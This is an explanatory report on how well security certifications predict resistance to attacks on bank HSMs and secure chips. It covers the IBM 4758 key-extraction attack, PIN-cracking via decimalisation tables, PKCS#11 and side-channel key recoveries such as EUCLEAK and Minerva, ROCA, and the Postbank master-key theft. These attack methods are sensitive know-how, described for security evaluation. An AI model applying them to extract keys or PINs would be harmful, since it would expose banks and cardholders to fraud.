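A search like this normally reveals whichever key it finds first, which might not be useful for the next step. Clayton and Bond again used their control over key parts, making all 16,384 keys by combining a single unknown key with the numbers from 0 to 16,383, so finding any one of them gave them the rest. They could pick a key from the set, build the next step of the attack on it straight away, and learn its value a day or two later.

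Triple DES should still have stopped the attack, because no board could search for a 112-bit key. But the CCA also allowed triple-DES keys with two identical halves, for compatibility with older equipment, and such a key is no stronger than single DES. The CCA stored the two halves of each key separately and did not check that they belonged together. By swapping halves between weak keys, the attacker could assemble a full-strength key whose value he could later work out. The module would then export the bank's valuable keys encrypted under that key.

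Bond's earlier outline of the attack had needed three visits to the module, with a week to a month of computing between them. The version that he and Clayton ran needed one. The University of Cambridge website gives the requirements as follows:

- about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the device
- one person's permission to combine key parts
- the $995 board
- about two days of computing

The visit takes only 10 minutes, according to the conference paper. Clayton and Bond ran the full attack twice in 2001. Its two searches took a total of 27 hours the first time and 32 hours the second.

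"One person's permission" is a simplification, because the attack also used the permissions to export keys, encrypt data and generate keys with identical halves, according to the University of Cambridge list of questions and answers. By its estimate, three or four people in a bank would have the necessary access, such as managers and security officers who help load keys. Anyone else would first have to steal a password from one of them.

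Clayton and Bond also explain why a thief with this much access wouldn't just change his own bank balance. Double-entry bookkeeping and logs held at several sites make a false balance hard to hide. Banks monitored commands to the security module much less closely. All of its output is encrypted, and the people who write audit procedures may not realise that unreadable output can be worth stealing.

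### Whether the attack refutes the certificate

The IBM 4758 had the highest FIPS grade, yet one dishonest officer could get keys out of it. IBM was right, in a narrow sense, to deny that this was a case of a high grade failing to predict resistance to an insider, although it looks like a clear one.

The 4758 had four layers of software. Layers 0 and 1 start the device and control what anyone can load into it, Layer 2 is the operating system, and Layer 3 is the application that does the bank's work. Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*, a list kept by one of the device's designers, and the Cambridge answers together show what the laboratories had examined in the original model:

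| Part of the device | FIPS 140-1 validation |
|---|---|
| Hardware with Layers 0 and 1 | Level 4, November 1998 |
| Layer 2, operating system | Level 3, November 2000 |
| Layer 3, the CCA | None |

IBM had made this public. According to a copy of the entry kept by Cryptsoft, the first Level 4 certificate lists the module as the coprocessor with "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1" (Miniboot is IBM's name for the loading software). In the public security policy for the next model, IBM (2000) says that the validation covers only the hardware and these two layers. To count as a FIPS-compliant module in operation, the device also needs validated software in Layers 2 and 3. By that definition, a bank running the CCA had no validated module once the application had started.

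The policy also qualifies what the Level 4 platform guarantees. If a message carries the signature of a particular application on an untampered card, either that application sent it or the application disclosed its key. The CCA attack falls within this exception, because the hardware and loading software did everything IBM had claimed for them, but the application they ran disclosed keys.

In a November 2001 statement, reproduced on the University of Cambridge page on reactions, IBM maintained that the certification "remains unaffected by the methods described". Bond and Clayton agreed, but they objected to the marketing. An IBM brochure for the later models, for instance, described the CCA as software to load into the "FIPS 140-1 certified Coprocessor". That description is accurate, but a bank could easily take it to mean that a laboratory had tested the commands its staff would use. Bond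 and Clayton thought that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand what the validation left out.

The attack shows that the Level 4 certificate was no evidence, in either direction, about an insider who sends commands. The certificate therefore left out most of what a bank worried mainly about its own staff needed to know. The attack doesn't show that the Level 4 tests were bad at predicting what they covered.

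If IBM had submitted the CCA as well, the outcome would probably have been mostly the same. The weaknesses in combining key parts and in exchanging key halves were in the specification, so a tester who checked each command against its documentation would have found that it worked as described. The one exception was a bug that IBM discovered when it studied the attack. The CCA would export a full-strength key under a key with identical halves, although the specification prohibited this. The bug made one stage of Clayton and Bond's work unnecessary. A conformity tester can find this kind of error by trying to break the documented rule.

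IBM later validated at least one module that includes its application. NIST's *Certificate #4558* covers the IBM 4770 with its PKCS#11 command set, at overall Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. A buyer can at least be sure that a laboratory looked at the individual commands.

### IBM's reply and repair

IBM also argued that the attack was infeasible in realistic systems. The attack assumes that a trusted insider can run programs of his choice on the host and carry the results away, and under industry practice, banks should prevent both. The UK banks' trade body instead claimed that the 4758 was no longer in use and that banks now chose PINs at random. This puzzled Bond and Clayton, who considered the 4758 state of the art. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked individual banks, several said they did not use it and others refused to comment.

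IBM's argument has some merit, because Clayton and Bond worked in a simulated bank, and a real one has guards, access logs and compulsory holidays during which a colleague may notice something odd. But the bank bought the module to protect its keys from insiders, and IBM's argument relies on these other measures to protect the module from them. If a locked room and honest staff are enough to keep the keys safe, the Level 4 case adds little.

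IBM's CCA team had known about this type of attack for almost a year when the researchers published. The September 2001 manual contained no sign of a repair. In November IBM advised customers to disable the command for loading key parts and to use public-key methods instead. On 5 February 2002 it released version 2.41 of the CCA, which made two main changes.

Under the new rules, a person who adds a part to a key can no longer also declare the key finished. Someone else, who cannot modify the key, checks the completed key against a test value and activates it. The module also no longer exports keys with two different halves under keys with identical halves. According to the Cambridge website, the result was "a much safer product" because no single individual could damage a key.

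IBM made both changes optional by adding permissions that switch the repairs off, so that customers could install the new version for other reasons without changing their procedures. According to IBM's list of changes, customers can "regress to less-secure operation" by enabling one of these permissions.

The repair also did not protect against commands that IBM added later. In *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) examined version 2.5, which had two new commands for chip-card payments. As with the Visa module, the additions introduced a weakness, which once again let an attacker expose secret keys and PINs in the clear.

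### Stealing PINs without stealing a key

Some command-level attacks steal what a key protects without extracting any key from the module. When an HSM computes a PIN, its last step is to convert four hexadecimal digits to decimal ones. It uses a table that normally leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5. In many HSMs, the host supplied this table with each command, so a dishonest programmer could supply a different one.

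If he changes the entry for one digit, the HSM's answer changes if that digit occurs in the PIN and stays the same otherwise. Without this trick, a programmer who tries the 10,000 four-digit PINs one after another needs 5,000 attempts on average. With it, ten queries show which digits the PIN contains. A PIN with three different digits has 36 possible arrangements, the most of any case, so the programmer needs at most 46 queries. Bond and Piotr Zieliński refined the method in *Decimalisation Table Attacks for PIN Cracking* (2003) and reduced the average to about 15 queries.

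The HSM's error checks could also leak PINs. Banks encrypt a PIN together with the customer's account number. When an HSM decrypts the result, it removes the account number and checks that each remaining digit is between 0 and 9, which catches accidental mix-ups. Jolyon Clulow found that a programmer who repeatedly gives the wrong account number on purpose can use the pattern of passes and failures to narrow a PIN digit to two possibilities. Further tricks determine which one is correct.

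Tamper protection is irrelevant to both attacks. Tests that check only whether a key can leave the module are also irrelevant, because customers lose their money even though the key stays inside.

### Tokens and HSMs that use PKCS#11

PKCS#11 is a standard command set for cryptographic devices, from USB tokens to HSMs. The owner of a key can forbid its export altogether or mark it "sensitive", which lets it leave the device only in encrypted form. Programs refer to a key by a handle and never receive its value.

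The standard allows conflicting permissions. For example, a device may let one key both encrypt other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data. A user can then export a sensitive key encrypted under that key and ask the device to decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data, which reveals the sensitive key unencrypted. Clulow had described weaknesses of this type by 2003.

*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) tested 17 commercial tokens for sequences of commands that would reveal a sensitive key. Its program, Tookan, queried each device to find out which functions it supported and built a model of its command set. A model checker (a program that explores the possible sequences of steps) then searched for a sequence that would reveal a key, and Tookan ran any it found on the real device. Tookan extracted keys from nine tokens. The other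 eight had severely restricted functions. The sample was limited to products the researchers could get hold of, so the result isn't a failure rate for the market, and a USB token is a much simpler device than a bank's HSM.

Working for the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, Bedrune and Campana attacked a FIPS Level 3 HSM, a PCI Express card from a vendor they chose not to name. Their attacker controls the host but has no login on the card, so is weaker than the officer in the 4758 attack, who had permission to load key parts.

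The flaws they found were ordinary programming errors. The card offered about 70 functions and about 250 mechanisms for carrying them out, including several for telephone networks. One of these copied a key into a 16-byte space without checking the key's length. To find more flaws, the two researchers wrote a fuzzer, a program that alters valid messages at random and watches for crashes. They found 14 vulnerabilities with it, including one that let an attacker without a login run his own program inside the HSM.

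After that, the attacker faced few other defenses. Every process on the card ran with full privileges, and the operating system, a 2009 version of Linux, had none of the usual hardening. The card stored all its users' secrets in one area of memory and encrypted them with the same key. The final program switched off the PIN check, logged in as administrator, and copied out the encrypted secrets and the key, so the attacker could decrypt the secrets on another computer.

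Bedrune and Campana also found a way to bypass the vendor's firmware signature. The card checked that an update's signature was valid but not who had signed it, so an attacker could install their own firmware. The researchers built a version that survived later official updates and could tamper with the card's random numbers. The vendor fixed the flaws they reported, but the card could not verify its own software at start-up, and an attacker could bring the vulnerability back by reinstalling an old version.

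This case counts against the certificate more heavily than the attack on the 4758 does. The attacker needed no accomplice and no role on the HSM, and he got every secret in it, including keys marked as non-exportable. But it is only one product, and the researchers warn that they have not studied other models or vendors. They needed a few weeks to reverse-engineer the firmware, plus the time to develop the attack, which is well within the three person-months that ENISA suggests for testing a new smartcard chip. An evaluator with that much time and a fuzzer might well have found the same errors, but FIPS testers work from the documented commands rather than sending random input.

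### Searching a command set by machine

Anderson asked in 2000 how a designer could be sure that no chain of 17 commands would leak a key. With 150 commands, there are 150^17, or roughly 10^37, chains of that length, even before counting different inputs, so nobody can check them all by hand.

Formal analysis makes the search manageable by treating commands as rules. Under each rule, a user who holds certain items can obtain another. For example, a user with E(Km, K1) and E(Km, K2) can obtain E(Km, K1 ⊕ K2). A program starts with what an insider has, applies every rule repeatedly, and reports if a secret appears. Dennis Longley and Simon Rigby built tools for this in the late 1980s. Bond later used a simple version on the Visa module and discovered that the module treated PIN derivation keys and cash-machine keys as the same type, which let a programmer use it to compute any customer's PIN.

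If the search ends without finding an attack, the designer has some assurance, but only about the model. The program will miss attacks that depend on the properties of exclusive-or unless the rules include those properties. The rules describe the specified behavior, so they don't cover coding errors such as Ledger's unchecked key length. Clayton and Bond expected future attacks to combine mistakes in a specification with faults in the code, and they doubted that analysis of either one alone would find such attacks. They suggested trying out theoretical attacks in practice. They had found a second case of the key-halves flaw in the CCA only because they had to make their own attack work.

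Certification requires some of this. FIPS 140-1 required formal methods in the design at Level 4, and the 4758's designers produced a formal model of their device for the validation, but the model covered the platform, not the CCA. The Common Criteria require a formal model of a product's security policy at EAL6 and EAL7, but it covers only the rules in the vendor's security target, so a vendor that makes no claim about command sequences doesn't have to prove anything about them. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had yet to see a convincing protection profile for a command set. The attack catalogue for smartcards does oblige evaluators to consider unexpected commands, so a chip at AVA_VAN.5 has had some of this scrutiny from a person, though not necessarily from a model checker.

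### Offering fewer commands

Removing or disabling a command prevents insiders from misusing it. The eight tokens on which Tookan found no attack support this defence, as does IBM's emergency advice to disable the loading of key parts. In principle it is also the easiest defence, because a bank only has to withdraw permissions that its software never uses.

Vendors add commands because customers ask for them, and keep old ones because some customer's system still depends on them. The CCA allowed keys with identical halves for this reason, and Ledger's card had telephone-network functions that a bank would never call. A module with too few commands can be useless. A bank has to verify PINs, for example, and an HSM that does this will always return some information about them.

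FIPS 140 requires the vendor to document the module's services and the roles that may use them, and the laboratory checks that the module restricts each service to its permitted roles. The standard does not address whether a service is dangerous or whether a customer needs it. The payment card industry (PCI) HSM standard goes further by requiring that unexpected sequences of commands and wrong parameters do not cause the device to output PINs or other sensitive data in the clear. A bank that worries about its host administrators should therefore give more weight to a PCI approval than to a FIPS level, at least for protecting PINs.

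### Dual control inside the module

The module itself must enforce dual control, because a form with two signatures doesn't stop a person who can send the module both halves of an operation. Bond and Anderson proposed several ways to do this when loading a key. The module could combine the key parts with a hash function, which scrambles its input, instead of exclusive-or. A custodian who altered her part would then change the key in a way she couldn't predict, so the key-type attack would no longer work. The module could also block the use of a new key until the key matches a check value. With any of these methods, each custodian needs a separate permission, or one could perform another's step.

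They thought the old routine for some copies of the Visa module was still a good model. Three officials stood around the machine while someone turned a special key to unlock it, and the officials entered their parts of the new cryptographic key in a single operation. That key became active only if the parts together produced the right check value.

IBM's current command set supports much of this separation of duties. In *Key Part Import2 (CSNBKPI2)*, a manual page for a newer key-loading command, IBM tells programmers to separate the person who adds key parts from the person who declares the key complete. The list in IBM's *Required commands* shows that the command has a separate permission for each step and that the module counts how many parts a key still needs. However, one listed permission lets a user load a key that needs only one part.

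At FIPS 140 Level 3, a module that accepts a key in separate components must authenticate the person entering each one and require at least two components to form the key. These rules stop a single officer from learning the key, but not from altering it. The CCA's original procedure, with its three officers and three logins, could have satisfied these requirements.

A bank's own settings can also undo the protection. IBM's command set still supports programs that load keys the older way, in which the last custodian both adds a part and completes the key. It also includes the permission that lifts the restriction on key halves. IBM describes this permission as less secure and "not recommended", but an administrator authorized to change roles on the module can enable it.

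## Attackers with the device in their hands

Suppose the bank's technician carries the HSM to a workbench instead of using its commands. He can open the case, or he can leave it shut and measure what leaks out. Certified devices have strong defences against being opened. The best-known key recoveries from certified products used leaks instead, and one of them needed no access to the device at all.

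### What the case keeps out

The simplest defence is a seal or an opaque coating that shows damage. It doesn't prevent an attack, and it helps only if someone later inspects the module and knows what an undamaged one looks like. It is still useful against a technician who wants to copy the key and put the module back unnoticed. A hard coating also slows him down, and he may destroy the chips while scraping it off.

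The zigzag conductors around a module such as the 4758 form a sensor mesh. If a drill breaks one conductor or connects two, the module erases its keys. According to the security policy for the 4764, a successor to the 4758, the tamper circuit connects the power supply of the most sensitive memory to ground, which drains it almost at once (IBM, 2007). Separate code wipes the data buffers at the same time. The working memory loses its contents a few milliseconds after the power goes. The flash memory keeps its data, but that data is encrypted and the key to it has been erased.

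The 4764 also has an external wire that the bank can cut to destroy the secrets before sending the module away for service, which protects them from couriers and repair shops. The mesh does not protect against an employee inside the factory, because the protection is not yet active there. IBM claims only that the module keeps its secrets "despite most foreseeable physical or logical attack".

Voltage and clock-speed sensors guard against an attacker who disturbs the device without touching the mesh. Anderson and colleagues explain that cutting the supply voltage for a few microseconds could reset the bit that protected the memory of early microcontrollers. Doubling the clock speed for a similarly short time made some processors skip an instruction, such as the one that acts on a failed password check. The Cambridge group could also set or clear any single bit in a microcontroller's memory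 with light from a second-hand $30 camera flash mounted on a microscope.

Good smartcard chips therefore have light sensors and a miniature mesh in their top layer of metal. A skilled attacker can bypass that mesh by shining infrared light through the back of the chip. The mesh of a Level 4 HSM surrounds the electronics on every side, including the back.

### Leaks that pass through the case

All these defences react to something that the attacker does to the device. A side-channel attacker lets the device work normally and measures it. Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, showed in the mid-1990s that the time a device takes to compute a signature can reveal its private key. In 1998 he published differential power analysis, which works as follows:

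1. The attacker records the power that the device draws during several hundred computations.
2. He guesses one bit of the key and works out in which of the computations a certain circuit would have switched on if the guess were right.
3. He sorts the recordings into two piles accordingly. If the piles differ on average, the guess was right, and he moves on to the next bit.

Anderson and colleagues report that power analysis worked on most smartcards then on the market, even for attackers who knew nothing about the chip's design. A small coil held close to the chip can work even better, because it picks up the electromagnetic field of one part of the chip rather than the power use of the whole chip.

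Digital signatures are a delicate target. Most of the attacks below are on ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. To sign a message, the device chooses a fresh random number k, computes a public number r from it, and then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a short digest of the message and N is a public constant. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod N. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns the k behind a single signature can turn the formula round and get the private key:

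d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N

Partial knowledge of k is also dangerous. If an attacker knows that a 256-bit k starts with eight zeros, the signature gives him about eight bits of information about d. In principle, 256/8 = 32 such signatures are enough to determine the whole key. A mathematical technique called lattice reduction then finds it in seconds or minutes. A device can easily reveal how many zeros k starts with, because carelessly written code skips them and finishes sooner.

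### Two chips that signed too quickly

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, in *TPM-FAIL*, found code like this in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip meant to keep keys safe even from its computer's operating system. The chip, made by STMicroelectronics, was certified under Common Criteria at EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 at Level 2. Each extra zero at the start of k reduced the signing time by about 0.2 per cent.

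The researchers used administrator rights to change the software that communicates with the chip, timed 40,000 signatures in about 80 minutes and computed the key from the 35 fastest. They didn't need a probe or an oscilloscope, so a host administrator can run this attack as well as a technician can, without going near the machine.

The TPM's protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks, so the evaluation should have caught the flaw. The researchers informed the manufacturer in May 2019, and by September they had tested an updated version that resisted the attack. STMicroelectronics announced certified firmware updates in *Information on ECDSA signature generation* and added that other measures in the system could also stop the attack. Moghimi and colleagues found a similar leak in Intel's firmware-based TPM. They recovered a server's private key by timing 45,000 connections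 from another computer on the local network, so that attack did not require an insider.

*Minerva*, a web page by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University, reports the same type of flaw in the Athena IDProtect smartcard. Using an ordinary card reader and a laptop, the group recovered the key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour. The accompanying paper by Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, also titled *Minerva*, describes the chip as FIPS 140-2 certified. *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack*, from the Pwnie Awards, gives the card's Common Criteria grade as EAL4+.

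In this case the evaluators had an excuse. The chip came with a software library that offered a secure and a fast version of the signature function. The library's 2009 security target warned that the fast version had no protection against power analysis and "must not be used for secure data". Athena apparently used it anyway, as the vendor confirmed to CRoCS. A 2012 Common Criteria certificate excluded the card's ECDSA function from the security requirements. The FIPS laboratories did not have to test for side channels, although the vendors claimed resistance to them in their own FIPS documents. The insecure function had been part of a certified library for about ten years, and a careful reader of the 2009 document could have known it was insecure. Owners of the cards probably cannot fix them because they have no access to the firmware.

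Attacks also get easier after a device is certified. The TPM attack originally needed 40,000 signatures to recover the key. With the Minerva paper's improved mathematics, about 900 signatures from the same timing data were enough. At the speed of the STMicroelectronics chip, an attacker could collect that many in about two minutes.

### The Titan key

Security keys are small devices that people plug into a computer to log in to websites. Each holds ECDSA private keys that should never leave it. In 2021 the French company NinjaLab extracted a private key from a Google Titan security key, using electromagnetic leakage from its chip, which belonged to NXP's P5x family. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), NinjaLab's report on a later attack, states that the attacker needed the Titan for about 10 hours and then about 6 hours of computing, which he could do after returning it.

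*Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, from Tangem, a company that sells cryptocurrency wallets, puts the cost of the equipment at about $13,000 and notes that opening the plastic case leaves visible damage. The P5x chip family had last passed a Common Criteria evaluation in 2015, six years before NinjaLab published. By then the design was old, and NXP was slowly replacing it with newer families. This example therefore reveals little about chips with a current certificate.

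### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

EUCLEAK is harder to dismiss. It targeted a YubiKey 5Ci, a security key built on Infineon's SLE78 chip, which was certified at EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5.

To sign, the chip has to compute k⁻¹. Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a long chain of divisions, and the time each division took depended on the numbers involved. To protect against timing attacks, the library first multiplied k by a random number, called a mask, so that the divisions never used k itself. But an attacker could reconstruct the masked number from the timings, and the mask was short enough that he could then try possible masks until one gave the right private key.

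The measurement takes a few minutes, with a coil half a millimetre across held just above the chip. The computation took Roche about 24 hours, and he expects better software to cut this to less than one hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000 and fits in a backpack. For the YubiKey he also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, which he considers unnecessary. The attacker must cut open the plastic case, which takes a few minutes, and repackage the device to keep its owner from noticing. The attacker must also repeat the measurement for each private key wanted.

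Finding the flaw took far longer. The project ran for two years with long pauses, and Roche abandoned it at one point. He had no access to Infineon's source code, so he bought a cheap Feitian smartcard that had the same type of chip and accepted keys he chose. He learned most from watching the card *check* signatures. Checking involves no secret, so the designers had left out some countermeasures there, which made the underlying arithmetic easier to see.

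The flaw passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for Infineon's TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for its other chips, even though evaluators get the source code at the start. The time needed to find the flaw doesn't excuse this on its own, because ENISA's scoring already adds points for a long search. By a rough count, an attack that takes an expert more than four months to work out and a proficient thief up to a week to repeat scores at most 24 points, below the 31 the chip needed.

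Roche told the companies about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped the new version in May. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so keys sold before then remain vulnerable. By late July, Infineon had a working repair, which used a mask as long as k. It neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips had the flaw. Roche declined Infineon's offer of a repaired chip to examine, because an evaluation laboratory with the source code could check the repair better than he could.

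The flaw also affects the YubiHSM 2, a hardware security module from Yubico that companies buy to protect their more valuable keys. GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists the device with firmware older than 2.4.0. The flaw's official severity is only 4.9 out of 10, according to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Scores of this type are lower when an attack requires physical access, which is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger on the internet, but a data-centre technician already has that access.

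| | STMicro TPM | Athena card | Google Titan | YubiKey 5Ci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | EAL4+; FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | EAL4+; FIPS 140-2 | Chip last certified in 2015 | Chip at EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5 |
| Access | Administrator rights on the host | Card in a reader | Device with its case open | Device with its case open |
| Time with the device | 80 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 hours | A few minutes, plus opening the case |
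| Equipment | Software | Card reader and laptop | About $13,000 | €10,000 to €40,000 |

The grades do not correspond to the time an attacker needs. The chip with the highest grade took the least time to record, but attacking it required better equipment than attacking the two EAL4+ products, and inventing the attack required far more skill.

### ROCA, an attack without the device

In 2017 researchers published an attack called ROCA on RSA keys that Infineon chips had generated. An RSA public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes has the private key. Recovering them is normally infeasible if the device chooses the primes at random, but Infineon's chips chose primes with a special structure. As Moghimi and colleagues summarise it, an attacker who knew the structure had far fewer possibilities to consider and could compute the private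 key from the public key alone.

The attacker needed only the public key, and did not have to steal the device, log in to it or know where it was. Seals, meshes, side-channel countermeasures and dual control therefore offered no protection. The error was also hard to notice from outside, because the keys worked normally and their factors were prime. A tester who checks only those things will pass the chip. Janovsky and colleagues list ROCA, with Minerva and TPM-Fail, among the key recoveries from products certified at high assurance levels.

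A guard at the machine-room door can help protect the bank against the Titan attack, in which a coil picks up signals leaking from the chip, but not against ROCA, in which the chip generates weak keys. The bank would have to replace every key affected by ROCA.

### How far these cases generalise

A high grade does not rule out a practical attack. EUCLEAK demonstrated one on a product that anyone could buy, against a function that had been evaluated at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade available. So a certificate does not guarantee that the product will defeat a stated attacker, because at least one chip certified at that grade did not.

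These cases don't show how often certified products fail. Researchers choose targets that are popular, cheap or suspicious, and they rarely write papers about the ones that held out. CRoCS is an exception because it also lists 11 cards and two other devices on which it found no timing leak. The group chose from what it could obtain, and a clean result rules out only a timing leak, so one leaking product in 14 is weak evidence that certified chips are fairly good. Two of the products without a timing leak, a Feitian A22 card and the YubiHSM 2, belong to product lines that were later found to have the EUCLEAK flaw.

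Moghimi and colleagues had a similar experience in 2019, when they noticed uneven timing in an Infineon TPM and concluded that it did not appear exploitable. Of the TPMs they tested, only Nuvoton's took constant time. A later Nuvoton security notice, *SA-002*, reports a timing leak in another of the company's TPMs. Independent experts can miss a side channel too, so a missed flaw does not prove that a laboratory was careless.

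The 80 evaluations also need careful handling. Suppose that each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the EUCLEAK flaw. The chance that all 80 would miss it is

0.95^80 ≈ 0.017

or less than 2 per cent. Either the real chance per evaluation was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluations were not independent. The second is likely to be at least part of the answer, because the same library came back year after year, and a laboratory has little reason to start from nothing on code that has already passed. Eighty certificates for one library are much weaker evidence than 80 separate attempts to break it. For the same reason, they should not count as 80 separate failures.

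There is also evidence in favour of the chips. Roche first attacked the main step of the signature, where the chip computes r from k, but the countermeasures there held. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, recounts how the security company NCC Group later tried to repeat EUCLEAK in two weeks. He made a coil from thin cable, soldered a relay to the security key to imitate a user's touch and captured the signal that Roche had described, but ran out of time before he could recover a private key. The homemade coil suggests that money is not much of an obstacle, but two weeks were too short even for a professional with Roche's full report. A technician would need training or a skilled partner to use this attack against his employer.

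Laboratories also learn from published attacks. Nuvoton's notice credits the TPM-Fail research and a Common Criteria laboratory. Roche advises people to keep using a vulnerable security key rather than a product without a secure chip. He thinks the certified chips are better than the alternative. That is the weakest of the three readings of "predicts", and nothing in these cases contradicts it.

### The Level 4 enclosure

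These attackers targeted small chips in plastic cases or on a computer's circuit board, so none of them had to get through a tamper-responding enclosure. Clayton and Bond did extract keys from a module with such an enclosure, but they used the module's commands and left the enclosure's mesh alone. These attacks are therefore no evidence that a mesh like IBM's would fail.

The enclosure might also help against some side channels. Roche had to cut open the YubiKey because a small coil picks up too little signal from further away. An HSM whose mesh and resin keep the coil at a distance would probably be harder to attack this way, although the mesh is there for another purpose. The enclosure would not help against a timing leak, because the attacker measures the time from the host.

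An absence of published break-ins would still be hard to interpret. The obvious explanation is that the devices are strong. Anderson and colleagues, who have broken many other devices, called the designs fairly mature in 2005. They thought a buyer who spent enough could greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, attacks that require unsupervised access to the device. The Level 4 laboratory tests also suggest that the devices are strong.

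Cost is another explanation. A researcher can practise on a cheap smartcard for two years and still have a working card. An HSM costs far more, and a 4758 that detects an intrusion makes itself inoperable, so each mistake may ruin a module. A university group could easily decide to study something else.

Successful attacks might also stay secret. An intelligence agency or a criminal who can open a bank's HSM has good reason to keep quiet. Manufacturers and laboratories presumably know the most about how the meshes fail, but they have little reason to publish the details.

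Finally, attackers may not bother with the mesh because there are easier ways in. Sean Smith, one of the 4758's designers, later contrasted its state-of-the-art hardware with the financial command set it usually ran, which had turned out to be the weakest part of the system. If so, the lack of physical break-ins would show only that the mesh was stronger than the commands.

If the devices are strong, the bank can worry less about a technician alone with the module, but if researchers are short of money, a rich attacker may succeed where they have not tried. Independent teams could find out which explanation is right by attacking a few dozen modules and publishing how many still protected their keys.

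Even then, the defender would have one advantage. A thief can practise on modules he has bought, but only one module holds the bank's master key, and triggering its mesh erases the key. The attacker with a coil can keep trying, because a failed measurement erases nothing.

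## What was evaluated and what is running

Even the strongest mesh protects only the copy of the key inside it. A bank also has to back up its master key, share other keys with its partners, choose settings for the HSM and install firmware updates. After a few years, the system guarding the keys may differ a good deal from the product the laboratory examined, while the certificate remains on the public list unchanged.

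### The certification boundary

The certification boundary encloses the parts that the laboratory evaluated, in specific versions and with specific settings. Under FIPS 140, the vendor defines a perimeter that contains all the module's hardware, firmware and software. Under the Common Criteria, the security target defines a "target of evaluation" and assigns everything else to the "operational environment". The laboratory accepts the vendor's assumptions about that environment without testing them.

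Suppose a bank buys an HSM whose certificate covers firmware 2.1 in the approved mode of operation:

| Item | Inside the boundary |
|---|---|
| HSM with firmware 2.1 in the approved mode | Yes |
| The same HSM with the approved mode switched off | No |
| The same HSM with firmware 2.2 | Not until the scheme accepts the new version |
| Host computer and the bank's own software | No |
| Backup copies of the master key in the bank's safes | No |
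| Custodians and security officers | No |

The certificate can be accurate and still mislead the bank if a copy of the key exists outside the module, or if the module's settings or version differ from those evaluated.

Vendors choose which parts of a product are evaluated, and their choices are sometimes odd. Patel lists this as the first of nine classes of failure in Common Criteria evaluations. A narrow boundary can exclude the functions that customers use most, as happened with the financial software on the IBM 4758. The vendor can also assign a security function to the environment, for example by declaring that the customer's staff directory handles authentication. The laboratory then assumes that authentication works. Patel thinks that each such decision may be reasonable, but that enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance.

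Janovsky and colleagues describe an extreme example, a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. They also cite an analysis of a Windows version certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. A buyer worried about insiders could read "EAL4" on that certificate and miss that the evaluation had excluded them.

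Patel's classification is one evaluator's synthesis of public documents and of work at a single US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mostly on network and server products. It is useful as a list of things to check, but Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs.

### The printed key at Postbank

Postbank, a state-owned South African bank, issues the cards on which millions of people receive social grants. In 2018 someone at its old data centre in Pretoria apparently printed its master key on plain paper, according to Finextra. Employees then stole the key. The theft became public when the Sunday Times published *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020), based on internal bank reports leaked to the newspaper.

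The bank used this key to generate the keys for its customers' cards. Packet Storm's *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* cites internal findings that the employees made more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions between March and December 2019 and took about 56 million rand ($3.2 million) from customers. Finextra adds that most of the transactions involved grant recipients' cards and that the theft went unnoticed for months.

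Anyone who holds such a master key can work out the keys on the cards made with it, so the bank could not fix the problem just by changing the key in its HSM. It had to replace about 12 million cards, at an estimated cost of 1 billion rand ($58 million), roughly 18 times what the thieves took. Between 8 and 10 million of these were social benefit cards, according to FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key*.

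In September 2019 the South African Reserve Bank, which oversees the country's payment system, gave Postbank 18 months to replace the cards. According to a report reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, the regulator also prohibited contactless offline transactions, in which a shop's terminal accepts a card without first contacting the bank that issued it. If this date and the dates of the fraud are right, the thefts continued for about three months after the regulator acted.

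The replacement took far longer than 18 months. GroundUp's *New deadline for phase-out of SASSA Gold Cards* describes further Reserve Bank notices in 2021, 2022 and 2023, a missed deadline in March 2025 and another extension, with about 450,000 of the old cards still in use. (SASSA is the agency responsible for the grants.) In July 2026, about 280,000 people still had to switch by 31 August, according to Damons (2026) in *SASSA Gold Card*. Five days before that deadline, and about eight years after someone printed the key, a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2026) was still asking whether Postbank could serve all of them in time, particularly older people and people with disabilities.

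The government and the press agree that the master key was compromised and that the cards had to be replaced, but the accounts differ on other points. In a reply to a parliamentary question, published by the monitoring website People's Assembly, the government confirms the compromise but denies that any grant recipient lost grant money as a result. It blames the fraud on poor control of the cards within the post office, while the leaked reports attribute it to the stolen key. Outsiders can't check either version. GroundUp dates the breach to 2021, but newspapers reported the theft in June 2020, so that date can't be right unless someone compromised a second key later.

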